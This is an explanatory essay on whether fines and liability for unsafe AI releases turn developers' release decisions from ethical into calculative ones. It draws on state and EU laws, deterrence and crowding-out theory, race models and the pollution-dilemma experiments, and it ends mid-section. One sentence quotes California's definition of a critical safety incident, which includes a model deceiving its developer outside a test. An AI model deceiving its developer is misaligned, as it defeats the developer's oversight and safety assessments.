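# Do penalties for unsafe AI releases turn safety decisions from ethical into calculative ones?

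## The question and the penalties AI developers face

The companies that build the most capable AI models have so far decided largely for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Governments are now tying financial penalties to that decision. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that let the state fine a developer for misstating risks or breaking its own safety rules. The European Commission can fine a developer a share of its worldwide turnover, and people who blame an AI system for an injury can sue. Lawmakers hope for deterrence, which means that the threat of a penalty makes people less likely to commit an act.

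Research on sanctions (formal penalties for breaking a rule) suggests that a person who held back because endangering others seemed wrong may start to weigh the penalty instead. Economists call it crowding out when a material incentive weakens a moral or social motive. In the best-known example, parents were charged a small fine for collecting their children late from day care, and more of them then came late. It is much less clear whether anything similar happens inside an AI company.

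### One release decision

Suppose a company has a new model ready for release. In testing, the model helped a simulated attacker break into a computer network in a few of several hundred attempts, even with its safeguards on. The testers cannot tell whether those were flukes or whether a patient criminal could get the same help reliably. Finding out would take another month, and a rival is about to launch. The company has to make a release decision: whether to make the model available, when, and with which safeguards.

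One of the researchers wants to use the month to investigate the warning before launch. She argues that the company owes this to the hospitals and small firms whose networks a criminal might attack, because they have no say in the launch. This is ethical reasoning, which means deciding by what one owes to the people who could be harmed. A company lawyer also wants the month, but because victims of an attack would sue and a warning that nobody followed up would look terrible in court. This is calculative reasoning, which means deciding by the expected gains and losses to oneself or one's firm, including penalties.

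Calculative and ethical reasoning can also both favour launching now. The head of sales calculates that the customers the rival will take are worth more than any likely fine. An engineer thinks the model will help defenders close far more security holes than it opens, and that a month's delay leaves people exposed.

So the verdict does not show the decision frame, which is the kind of decision a person takes the choice to be, such as an ethical one or a business one. Companies' public actions don't show it either. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill that exposes them to fines. A company would do that if it thought the duties were right, but also if it considered the maximum fine too small to matter.

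### Three claims, and three things called calculation

The worry about penalties contains three claims:

1. A penalty changes the decision frame.
2. The change makes decisions less safe.
3. The change outlasts the penalty.

A change of frame could happen without either of the other two. Before any law existed, the company might have delayed about half of its doubtful launches because someone persuaded the others that launching would be wrong. If a law then introduced a ruinous penalty, everyone might start counting costs and the company might delay all of them. The reasoning would have become more calculative and the decisions safer. With a trivial penalty, the same shift in reasoning could make decisions less safe, since people who now considered only cost would find hardly any. A penalty might also make decisions less safe without changing anyone's frame, for instance if the safety team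 spent a month on legal paperwork instead of testing.

Whether a penalty's effects persist after it ends deserves a separate question, because penalties for AI developers may not last. The superseded text in Counsel Stack's *New York Statutes* shows that New York's legislature originally set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut both to a tenth of those amounts before they took effect. California's law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state law that regulates AI developers. If a fine taught a company to treat releases as a matter of cost, and the fine was then removed, the company could be left without either the fine or its earlier ethical restraint. Removing the fine would do less damage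 if people went back to their old way of thinking.

"Calculation" is a slippery word here, and at least three different activities go by the name.

The one that matters for crowding out is the firm's expected cost. An expected penalty is the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a 1% chance of paying $1 billion in damages counts as $10 million. Only the difference that waiting would make enters the decision. Write *G* for the profit from launching a month early, *F* for the penalty, *p₁* for the chance of paying it after an immediate launch, *p₀* for the chance of paying it after a month of tests, and *L* for any other expected loss from going early, such as customers who leave after an accident. A purely calculating firm launches now if

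*G* > (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *F* + *L*.

Harm to strangers affects this inequality only to the extent that someone can make the firm pay for that harm or punish the firm in the market.

Weighing harms and benefits to everyone is a form of ethical reasoning, though it uses much the same arithmetic as weighing a company's own losses. An engineer who compares the attacks a release would prevent with those it would enable is multiplying probabilities by outcomes, but counts harm to a stranger in full whether or not that stranger could win a lawsuit. A researcher who hears employees talk about probabilities and trade-offs therefore cannot conclude that penalties have crowded out ethical reasoning without knowing whose losses the employees are counting.

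Doing the minimum a rule requires may involve no calculation. Someone asks whether the company's safety policy requires the extra month, and a colleague checks and finds that it doesn't. People can comply in this way out of respect for the law or to stay out of trouble. The danger is that they stop considering concerns that no rule covers. Under California's law, a developer writes its own safety framework and faces a fine for breaking it. A developer could limit its exposure by writing a looser framework, though it would have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

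### Who decides and who pays

Several groups take part in a release decision at a large developer. Researchers run the tests and know best how unusual a result is. Safety staff compare the results with the company's thresholds and propose safeguards, and lawyers advise on legal duties and risks. Executives normally decide whether to release, but the board of directors can overrule or replace them.

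California's statute regulates this chain at two points, according to the copy in the online archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer must describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy a model. It must also give employees who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report danger, and share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses.

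The main penalty sections of the three state laws apply to the "large frontier developer" and not to individual officers or employees. The researcher who found the worrying result therefore faces no penalty under those sections, whatever she recommends. She may hold shares or fear for her job, but any calculating she does about fines is mostly on the company's behalf. Executives and lawyers are more likely to have the amounts in mind. An experiment that fines the person making the choice is thus a rather loose model of a release decision.

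Insurance can further weaken the link between a release decision and its penalty. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect that heavier liability would give insurers a much larger role, and they use cyber insurance as a guide to what would follow. Cyber insurers could not measure how well a client protected itself, so they mostly set premiums by revenue or industry sector. A client that spent more on security often paid no less. An AI developer with such a policy would experience liability as an annual premium that barely changed with any one release.

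### The penalties in December 2026

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Its two main forms are negligence, where a defendant has to pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, where it has to pay however careful it was. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas as standard cases of strict liability. American product liability, the law on injuries from products, mixes the two forms in proportions that vary by state. Courts mostly award compensation, which matches the victim's loss, but they can sometimes add punitive damages to punish and deter.

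Fines work differently, because a regulator can impose or seek one for a broken rule even when nobody has been harmed. The three American state laws all cover "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and aim their fines at developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose penalty section appears in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. The amounts of the fines in Illinois SB 315 come from the Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text. The EU AI Act's fines for providers of general-purpose AI models are set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*. A new EU product liability directive covers defective software of every kind, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. In the United States, injured people have to rely on ordinary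 lawsuits, which Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* surveyed in August 2026.

| Law | Trigger | Maximum | Who pays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Missing or non-compliant document; materially false or misleading statement about risk; unreported critical safety incident; breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developer | AGORA |
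| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same four | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Large frontier developer | Public.Law |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028) | The same four, plus failure to have an independent audit; separately, a missing or false disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for the disclosure statement | Large frontier developer; for the disclosure statement, whoever develops, deploys or operates the model | Illinois General Assembly |
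| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intentional or negligent breach of the Act; withheld or misleading information; refusal of a requested measure or of access for an evaluation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Provider of the general-purpose AI model | European Commission |
| EU product liability directive (products marketed after 9 December 2026) | Harm from a defective product: death, injury, damage to private property or data | No cap | Manufacturer, including an AI provider; in some cases importer, EU representative, distributor or platform | Legal 500 |
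| US negligence and product liability suits | Harm that the plaintiff can trace to a lack of reasonable care or, where a court treats AI as a product, to a defect | No single maximum; compensation and sometimes punitive damages | Developer, possibly sharing with the host, the deploying company or the user | van der Merwe and colleagues; Axios |

Harm triggers payment only in the last two rows. Schwarcz and Wolff loosely describe California's SB 53 as limiting penalties to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The death and damage thresholds are part of the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. The law fines developers for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow their own frameworks, so a developer that did all four would owe no fine under SB 53 even after a disaster.

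In the invented case, the worrying test would not count as a critical safety incident in California. That term covers death or injury from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Here the attacker was simulated and nobody was hurt. The company could lawfully launch the next morning if its own framework allowed it and it published a transparency report summarizing its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. If the framework required the month of tests, skipping them would be a violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. The New York and Illinois fines would not apply to a launch in December 2026.

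A negligence suit would centre on the month of testing. The jury would have to decide whether the company took reasonable care, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence that a company did not. Claims often fail when a third party misused the product in a way the defendant could not have foreseen, but a company that had watched its model help a simulated attacker would find it hard to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. As of August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT contributed to deaths and mental distress. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show carelessness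 in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

Under the European directive, careful testing would not in itself be a defence. If the model, working as an agent on somebody's home computer, destroyed that person's files, the owner would have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. The month of testing would therefore help the company only if the company used it to find and fix the defect. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive does not cover purely economic losses or property used exclusively for work, so a hospital could not claim compensation for its disabled network.

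The new directive's starting date also gives a calculating firm a small incentive to launch early, because a product marketed before 9 December 2026 stays under the 1985 directive. The advantage may be short-lived, since a substantial modification or update after that date can bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. National law may also lag behind the directive. Ireland had published no draft of its implementing legislation when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December.

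### How the sums compare

Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), relied on unnamed sources, so the figure is uncertain. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI would take in about $133,000 a minute and would need seven and a half minutes to bring in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Three per cent of $70 billion is $2.1 billion, which is about eleven days of revenue and 2,100 times the Californian maximum.

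A run rate of this kind is unaudited and usually scales up the revenue of a recent month or quarter to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it overstates what the company earned over the past twelve months. Article 101 instead uses turnover in the preceding financial year. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion, as Sherwood News reported in 2026. Three per cent of $20 billion is $600 million. This figure is rough because it also rests on a run rate, and it is a ceiling, since the Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate.

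For a company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer, with annual revenue of $500 million, the Californian maximum is 0.2% of that revenue, or about seventeen hours' worth. The two European limits, €15 million and 3% of annual revenue, are equal for a company of almost the same size, with revenue of €500 million.

American lawmakers have considered larger amounts. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a $100 million training run, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts New York first chose and then abandoned.

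The state fines therefore barely affect the inequality above. At a $70 billion run rate, a month's revenue is about $5.8 billion. If an early launch raised one month's profit by just 0.02 per cent of that revenue, the gain would exceed a Californian fine that the company was certain to pay. The amount of the fine alone will probably not make SB 53 a deterrent to a leading developer. Such a fine could still do harm if it led people to see a broken safety commitment as something with a low price.

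A violation will probably cost a company more than the fine, however. If a company breaks a statute meant to protect people from a certain kind of harm, and that harm follows, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. New York and Illinois bar private suits over violations of their AI laws, but an injured person can still sue for negligence, and a violation that carries a $1 million fine could become the main evidence in a case worth far more.

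Liability is also limited because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm to other people is $10 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $1 billion. That maximum stays the same if the possible damage doubles.

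## What theory predicts

A purely calculating firm launches early when the gain exceeds what it expects to lose. This rule applies the deterrence model, which the economist Gary Becker gave its modern form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (roughly, the satisfaction it would bring on average) is higher than that of spending the same time and resources on something else. He meant the model to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, so it extends easily to a developer that breaks its own safety framework.

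Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence, in slightly different notation, as

*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *F*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*),

where *Y* is the income from the offence, *F* is the punishment expressed in money, and *p* is the chance of conviction. For someone who cares only about the average outcome and is indifferent to risk, this comes down to *Y* − *pF*. Such a person offends if the income exceeds the expected penalty by more than the best lawful alternative would bring. A higher *p* or a higher *F* makes offences less attractive, and for this person doubling either has the same effect. Becker noted that people with experience as judges tend to think the chance of punishment matters more than its severity, and that no prominent theory explained why.

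Becker's model allows for conscience. He defined *Y* as monetary plus "psychic" income, so guilt can lower it just as a fine can. He also let the number of offences depend on a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, and he expected offences to fall if education made people more law-abiding. But when he claimed that heavier punishment reduces offences, he held all these other influences constant.

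The crowding-out hypothesis is that they do not stay constant. Write *O* for the number of offences and *w* for willingness to offend. The full effect of raising the fine is then

d*O*/d*F* = ∂*O*/∂*F* + (∂*O*/∂*w*) × (d*w*/d*F*).

The first term, ordinary deterrence, is negative. The second is positive if the fine makes people more willing to offend, and it could outweigh the first. If the fine makes people less willing, both terms are negative and the penalty works better than Becker's calculation suggests. The deterrence model doesn't determine the sign or size of the second term. The formula also describes gradual increases, but most of the damage might come from introducing a small fine where there was none. Further increases could then deter in the normal way.

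Becker said that his approach does not assume "lightning-fast calculation". It predicts what people do without specifying how they decide. If violations fell after a new fine, the drop would fit his approach equally well whether executives had calculated the expected penalty or had just become nervous.

### Prices and sanctions

Becker once called punishment a "price", and economists often think of law that way. Robert Cooter, a law professor at Berkeley, objected in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) that some misbehaviour ought not to be for sale. He defined a price as money someone pays for doing what the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what it forbids.

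A price makes the cost rise gradually as a person does more of the activity, while a sanction makes it jump at the line between the permitted and the forbidden, because anyone who goes one step over the line faces the full penalty. Cooter thought the typical sanction was more than large enough to deter most people, so he expected moderate changes in its size to alter few decisions and changes in the position of the line to alter many.

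California's SB 53 only partly fits this theory. A developer's costs do jump when it crosses the legal line, but a leading developer would hardly notice a jump of $1 million, and it sets much of that line itself when it writes its safety framework.

Cooter offered a test for whether a hard-to-classify law imposes a price or a sanction. A price usually varies with the harm and does not depend on the actor's state of mind, while a sanction usually depends on state of mind and need not vary with the harm. By this test, strict liability is a price and negligence is a sanction. The new European product liability directive therefore comes close to charging AI companies a price for the damage their defective products do. The European AI Act's fines for intentional or negligent breaches are sanctions. The American state fines for broken safety commitments are also sanctions, and a developer can owe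 them even when nobody has been hurt.

The distinction also affects how much a wrongdoer should pay. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, argued that where the law permits an activity at a price, damages should equal the victim's loss, so that the injurer weighs that loss against the cost of preventing it. Where the law forbids an act, damages have to leave the wrongdoer worse off than if he had obeyed, so they are calculated from his gain. Cooter would also increase damages to account for the cases that enforcement misses.

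Courts cannot discover a price for some losses. A parent, for example, may be unable to make sense of the idea that money could make up for a child's death. For such cases, Cooter proposed calculating damages from the care that a community expects. If people think a company should spend $100 to reduce the chance of a child's death by 0.0001, damages should be $100 ÷ 0.0001, or $1 million. A calculating company would then take the precaution that ethical people already expected of it. This method is hard to apply to frontier AI because there is no settled community standard for, say, how long a developer should investigate when a few attacks in several hundred succeed.

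Cooter classified laws, but a company may not see a law the way its drafters did. Legislators can enact a sanction that executives treat as a price, especially if it costs them little. The usual explanation of the day-care case is that once there was a fee for lateness, parents could regard it as a service they had bought.

### What people infer from a penalty

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey gave the best-known psychological explanation of crowding out. People who do something because they think it is right see it as their own choice. If they experience a penalty as an attempt to control them, they lose some of that sense of choice and, with it, some of their motive. Frey's theory also allows for crowding in, because people who experience an intervention as support for what they were already trying to do may become more committed to it.

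Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, two French economists, put more weight on what people infer from an incentive. Someone who introduces one may reveal what they believe. Executives could infer from a maximum fine of $1 million that legislators do not consider a violation very serious. An incentive also makes motives harder to read. Before the fine, a company could win the trust of customers and staff by delaying a launch, and its executives could think well of themselves. Once the fine exists, people may think the company delayed to avoid it. If executives delayed launches partly to be seen as decent, that motive weakens.

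In that last case, the executives might think about the hospitals exactly as they did before, and only the reward for appearing conscientious would have shrunk. A moral or social motive can therefore weaken without the decision frame changing, so worse behaviour after a fine in an experiment does not establish that people reasoned calculatively. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick make the stronger claim that a weak sanction can turn an ethical decision into a business one.

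Expressive theories of law predict the opposite effect. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that lawmakers use law partly to express what a society values, and that this can change social norms independently of any punishment. Richard McAdams, another legal scholar, argued that a law coordinates people by giving them a shared expectation of what others will do. It also informs them, because a legislature's ban is evidence that something is dangerous or that many people disapprove of it. In *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, a review of McAdams's book and one other, Rasmusen (2015) observes that nobody believes penalties motivate all compliance, and questions whether they are even the typical motive.

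On this view, an engineer who thought rushed testing was normal in the industry might learn from a new fine that people outside it consider the practice wrong. Her moral reluctance to rush testing would then grow, and the fine would give her a further reason not to do it.

Cooter described how the effect could be large. Judges and juries express anger when they award punitive damages, and a convincing display of anger shows that the courts are committed to the rule. People then change their expectations of one another. Suppose each AI developer would gladly spend a month investigating a worrying result if its rivals did, but none wants to be the only one to wait. "Everyone waits" and "nobody waits" are both stable, because no developer gains by being the exception. A credible law could move the whole industry from the second pattern to the first with quite a small penalty. If only one pattern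 is stable, expression has no such lasting effect, and the law can only deter at the margin. Cooter also warned that law used this way can lose credibility if the shift does not happen.

The two camps therefore disagree about what people infer from a penalty. A large penalty with public condemnation should strengthen moral reluctance on the expressive account, while a routine fee with no blame attached seems most likely to crowd it out. The American state laws combine a finding that the company broke a safety rule with an amount that a leading developer earns in minutes. The theories are too imprecise to predict whether executives will take the finding or the amount more seriously.

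### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that an early release would gain a company *B* = $40 million, after subtracting any losses other than a legal penalty. Its decision-makers are morally reluctant to release early and would do so only for a gain above *m* = $50 million, so they wait.

A legislature now introduces a fine of *F* = $1 million. The company has a 50% chance of paying it if it releases early and no chance if it waits, so the expected penalty *pF* is $0.5 million. The company's total restraint is its moral reluctance *m* plus the expected penalty. If *m* stays at $50 million, total restraint rises to $50.5 million and the company still waits. If the fine causes *m* to fall to $35 million, total restraint is $35.5 million, which is less than the $40 million gain, so the company releases early.

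In general, let *d* be the amount by which moral reluctance falls. Total restraint was *m* before the fine and is *m* − *d* + *pF* after it. It has fallen if

*pF* < *d*.

Here $0.5 million is far less than $15 million. But lower restraint changes the decision only when the gain lies in the gap that has opened up:

*m* − *d* + *pF* < *B* < *m*.

With these numbers the gap runs from $35.5 million to $50 million. If the gain from release were smaller, the company would wait with or without the fine, and if it were larger, the company would release either way. Crowding out therefore does the most damage where moral reluctance only narrowly outweighed the gain from release. It does no damage at a company that had no moral reluctance, where a fine can only help.

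A larger fine can make up for the loss. The company waits again if 35 + 0.5*F* exceeds 40, which requires a fine above $10 million. Restoring the original level of restraint requires 35 + 0.5*F* to exceed 50, which means a fine above $30 million. A fine between those amounts leaves the company less restrained than it was before there was a fine, though this one release would not reveal it. For example, a $20 million fine brings total restraint to $45 million, so the company waits when the gain is $40 million but would release for $47 million, which it would have turned down before.

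The table shows total restraint in millions of dollars and the decision when the gain is $40 million. The last column covers an extreme case in which moral reluctance disappears completely.

| Fine, with a 50% chance of payment | *m* stays at 50 | *m* falls to 35 | *m* falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50.5: wait | 35.5: release | 0.5: release |
| $20 million | 60: wait | 45: wait | 10: release |
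| $40 million | 70: wait | 55: wait | 20: release |
| $90 million | 95: wait | 80: wait | 45: wait |

If the company has no moral reluctance, it will wait only if the fine exceeds $80 million, which is the $40 million gain from not waiting divided by the 50% chance that it has to pay. This fits Cooter's point that a prohibition has to take away more than the wrongdoer gained.

The chance that a company will have to pay a fine matters as much as the size of the fine. If that chance were 10%, the two thresholds for a company whose *m* had fallen to 35 would be $50 million and $150 million. If the law capped the fine at $1 million, no amount of enforcement would be enough, because even a fine that was certain to be paid would raise total restraint only to $36 million.

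Expressive theories predict that the fine would raise *m* instead. If the $1 million fine persuaded the decision-makers that early release was a more serious wrong than they had thought, and *m* rose to $60 million, they would now turn down gains of up to $60.5 million. The $10 million rise in *m* would be twenty times the expected penalty. If the fine had instead lowered *m* to $35 million and the legislature later abolished it, the company would go back to waiting if *m* recovered to $50 million, but would release if *m* stayed at $35 million.

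The example relies on some generous assumptions. It treats *d* as the same for every fine, although a very large fine might feel more controlling than a small one, or might signal that the matter is serious. It puts a dollar figure on conscience, which a researcher who would never risk strangers' safety for money might find absurd. It also adds a few executives' reluctance to a fine that the company pays.

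### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

Raising the penalty works only while the company can pay it, because liability cannot cost a company more than it has. In 2026 the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan used this limit to argue for one kind of liability over another in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. In his example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of property damage. The other carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion, but is considerably more profitable if nothing goes wrong.

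Under strict liability the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Either disaster would bankrupt it, both are equally likely, and the riskier method earns more. Other people would bear all of the extra $4 trillion of damage, so the price the developer pays, in Cooter's sense, no longer rises with the harm.

Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes extra precautions may persuade a jury that it acted with reasonable care, in which case it owes nothing and survives. Precautions can therefore still affect whether the company is held liable, even when a disaster is so large that further damage would not increase what the company can lose. Ramakrishnan argues that with the whole company at stake, even a modest improvement in the odds of escaping liability is a significant incentive.

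In his second example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in damage. It can buy one of three safety programmes: a basic one for $10 million that cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one for $50 million that cuts it to 0.5%, or a comprehensive one for $200 million that cuts it to 0.1%. If everybody's losses are counted, the comprehensive programme is clearly the best. It costs $200 million and leaves expected damage of $200 million, while the basic one leaves $2 billion.

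A developer that counts only its own expected costs buys the basic programme under strict liability. That programme has an expected cost of $60 million, made up of the $10 million price and a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Under a negligence rule that accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would pay only that programme's $50 million price, so it buys the advanced programme instead, which halves the risk.

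But a negligence rule alone would not lead this developer to adopt the comprehensive programme. With no safety programme, its expected loss is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so even complete immunity from liability is worth no more than that, and the comprehensive programme costs $200 million. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger programmes, but for the comprehensive one the incentive is smaller than the cost. Something else would have to make up the difference, such as regulation before release, fear for the company's reputation, or the developers' own moral reluctance. Crowding out that reluctance would therefore be especially harmful where possible harms far exceed what a company can pay, because no penalty it could pay would be large enough to replace it.

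Ramakrishnan anticipates the objection that real companies are less rational than his argument assumes, and replies that rational self-interest is a better assumption for sophisticated businesses than for other defendants. He also argues that negligence gives a company's top lawyer more influence, because she can tell its leaders that following or exceeding best practice gives some protection against ruin. Under strict liability she cannot say that, and the decision may pass to businesspeople and programmers who are less sensitive to the risk. This argument favors more calculative reasoning by people whose job is to be cautious, on the ground that it makes releases safer.

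The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, as Ramakrishnan reports him, argues for strict liability because under negligence a developer is liable only if it took too few precautions. If a model causes harm in a way that current science can neither predict nor prevent, no precaution was available, and a careful developer pays nothing for having released it. Strict liability, Weil argues, would make the developer consider whether to release the model at all. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can find it negligent to release a model with a large remaining risk. He adds that strict liability charges a developer for every harm, while much of the benefit, such as better defence against hackers, goes to people who never pay the developer. It could therefore discourage releases that do more good than harm. He also worries that liability of any kind gives developers a reason not to look for risks.

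### Races between developers

The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues have studied punishment in simulated races between AI developers. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) pair developers who compete for a large prize over many rounds. In each round a developer either follows safety precautions, which takes money and time, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. A developer that always skips them has a probability *p_r* of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more, and the researchers calculate which strategy becomes common.

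If all developers skip precautions, they all advance *s* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p_r*, where *p_r* is the risk of disaster. If the prize is large enough for other payoffs to be ignored, developers do better when all of them are safe as long as *s*(1 − *p_r*) is less than 1. With *s* = 1.5, that means a disaster risk above about 33%. But a careless developer always beats a careful one to the prize, so carelessness spreads in the model when the risk is below about 78%. When the risk is between about 33% and 78%, most developers therefore end up unsafe, although they would do better if all were safe.

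In this model, a careful developer can punish a careless rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, but doing so also slows the careful developer. Han and colleagues find that this reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle range of risk even when the punishment is not very efficient. When the risk is below 33% and punishment slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses risk-taking that is beneficial in the model, an effect they call over-regulation. Rewards that speed up careful developers avoid that problem, but in the middle range they are usually no better than punishment at reducing unsafe behaviour, and often worse.

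The finding about over-regulation depends on whose losses count. In the model, a careless developer loses its winnings in a disaster but no outsiders are harmed, which is how a one-in-three chance of disaster can come out as acceptable. If disasters also hurt people outside the race, skipping precautions would be best for everyone in a narrower range of conditions, and the range in which punishment did harm would also shrink.

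A second paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), models developers who can choose whether to promise each other that they will be safe. Either the other developer or an outside institution then punishes only those who promised and cheated. Developers that never promised can take risks without punishment, which avoids over-regulation when the risk is low. When the risk is intermediate, developers behave unsafely less often than they do under punishment without promises, partly because those willing to promise refuse to act safely with those who are not. Some cheats survive if punishment is weak. California's law is similar in that it fines developers that break their own frameworks, but large developers cannot opt out of having one.

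Neither model includes moral motives. The payoffs consist of costs, market income and the prize, and the 2020 paper mentions guilt only as a subject for future work. Punishment can therefore only make unsafe behaviour less profitable and cannot crowd out moral motives. A modeller could subtract a term *m*, representing moral motivation, from the payoff for skipping precautions and let *m* shrink when punishment begins, but neither paper does this.

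The models suggest that competition could also make ethical restraint disappear, even without penalties. A developer that delayed a release for ethical reasons would lose the prize to a careless rival, and others would copy the rival. If AI companies became more calculative in the years after a new law, the cause could therefore be the race rather than the law. Only a comparison with similar companies not subject to the law could separate the two effects.

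## Laboratory experiments on sanctions and decision frames

Researchers can't randomly assign AI companies to operate with or without a law, but psychologists can run a similar comparison with volunteers. They give everyone the same hypothetical dilemma, threaten some of them with a penalty, and compare the groups' decisions. The best-known experiments on penalties and decision frames used a dilemma about industrial pollution.

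### The pollution dilemma

Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick published three studies in 1999 under the title *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*. Participants played the manager of a plant that gave off toxic fumes. The industry had agreed to clean its emissions with equipment that was expensive to run, and each participant had to decide whether to keep to the agreement. Only some of them risked a fine for breaking it.

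This is a social dilemma. *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas* (Weber, Kopelman and Messick, 2004) defines a social dilemma as a situation in which each person gains by being selfish whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all of them are selfish. In the pollution case, cooperating means running the equipment.

Tenbrunsel and Messick found that people who faced a weak sanction cooperated less than people who faced none. They also asked participants what kind of decision they thought they were making. Participants who faced a possible fine were more likely to call it a business decision and less likely to call it an ethical one.

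*The Effects of Investigative Sanctioning Systems on Wrongdoing, Reporting, and Helping* (Chui and Grieder, 2019) reports that the chance of detection was 5% under the weak sanction and 50% under the strong one. A purely calculating manager runs the equipment only if the expected penalty exceeds the cost of running it, so the fine has to be more than twenty times that cost at 5% and more than twice at 50%. A weak sanction therefore gives a manager who has started to calculate little reason to comply.

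Tenbrunsel and Messick explain the result in two steps. The manager first works out what kind of decision she is facing, and a fine suggests that it is a business decision. If she sees it as an ethical decision instead, she then considers whether polluting would be wrong, regardless of the size of the penalty. The size becomes decisive only if she sees a business decision and compares costs. Cooperation should therefore be lower with a weak sanction than with none, and rise again as the sanction gets stronger.

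The first step resembles what Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011), in *Ethical Breakdowns*, call "ethical fading", in which people stop considering the ethical side of a decision. A manager in this state never asks whether her choice is right or wrong, so she doesn't weigh her conscience against the fine. This is the extreme case in the previous section's worked example, where moral reluctance falls to zero.

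Messick later worked with Weber and colleagues to fit the idea into a more general theory. They propose that people in a dilemma ask themselves, often without noticing, what a person like them does in a situation like this. The answer depends on how people classify the situation, and maximising their own payoff is only one of the rules they might then apply. Weber and colleagues expect economic models to predict behaviour best when the setting is not very social, the money is especially noticeable and the context calls for deliberate calculation. A fine plausibly creates at least the second condition.

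How people classify a decision can affect their behavior even without a penalty. In a 1999 experiment by Madan Pillutla and Xiao-Ping Chen, which Weber and colleagues describe, people behaved more competitively when they contributed to a joint investment than when they contributed to a social event.

The researchers in the pollution studies could attribute the drop in cooperation to the fine because they chose who faced it. They did not control who saw the decision as a business matter, so some participants may have chosen to pollute for another reason and then called it a business decision because that sounded better. To show that the frame itself changes behaviour, researchers would have to assign it to participants.

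### What a business frame changes

In *It's Just Business*, Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2021) assigned some people to a business frame and others to an ethical one, then measured how far each person misrepresented the facts. Their first study found that the business frame led to more misrepresentation than the ethical frame.

They then found that people in a business frame do more cost-benefit analysis, show less concern for others and think less abstractly. Psychologists call this last difference one of construal level. Someone thinking at a high level might describe a safety test as protecting the public, while someone at a low level might describe it as running another two hundred trials.

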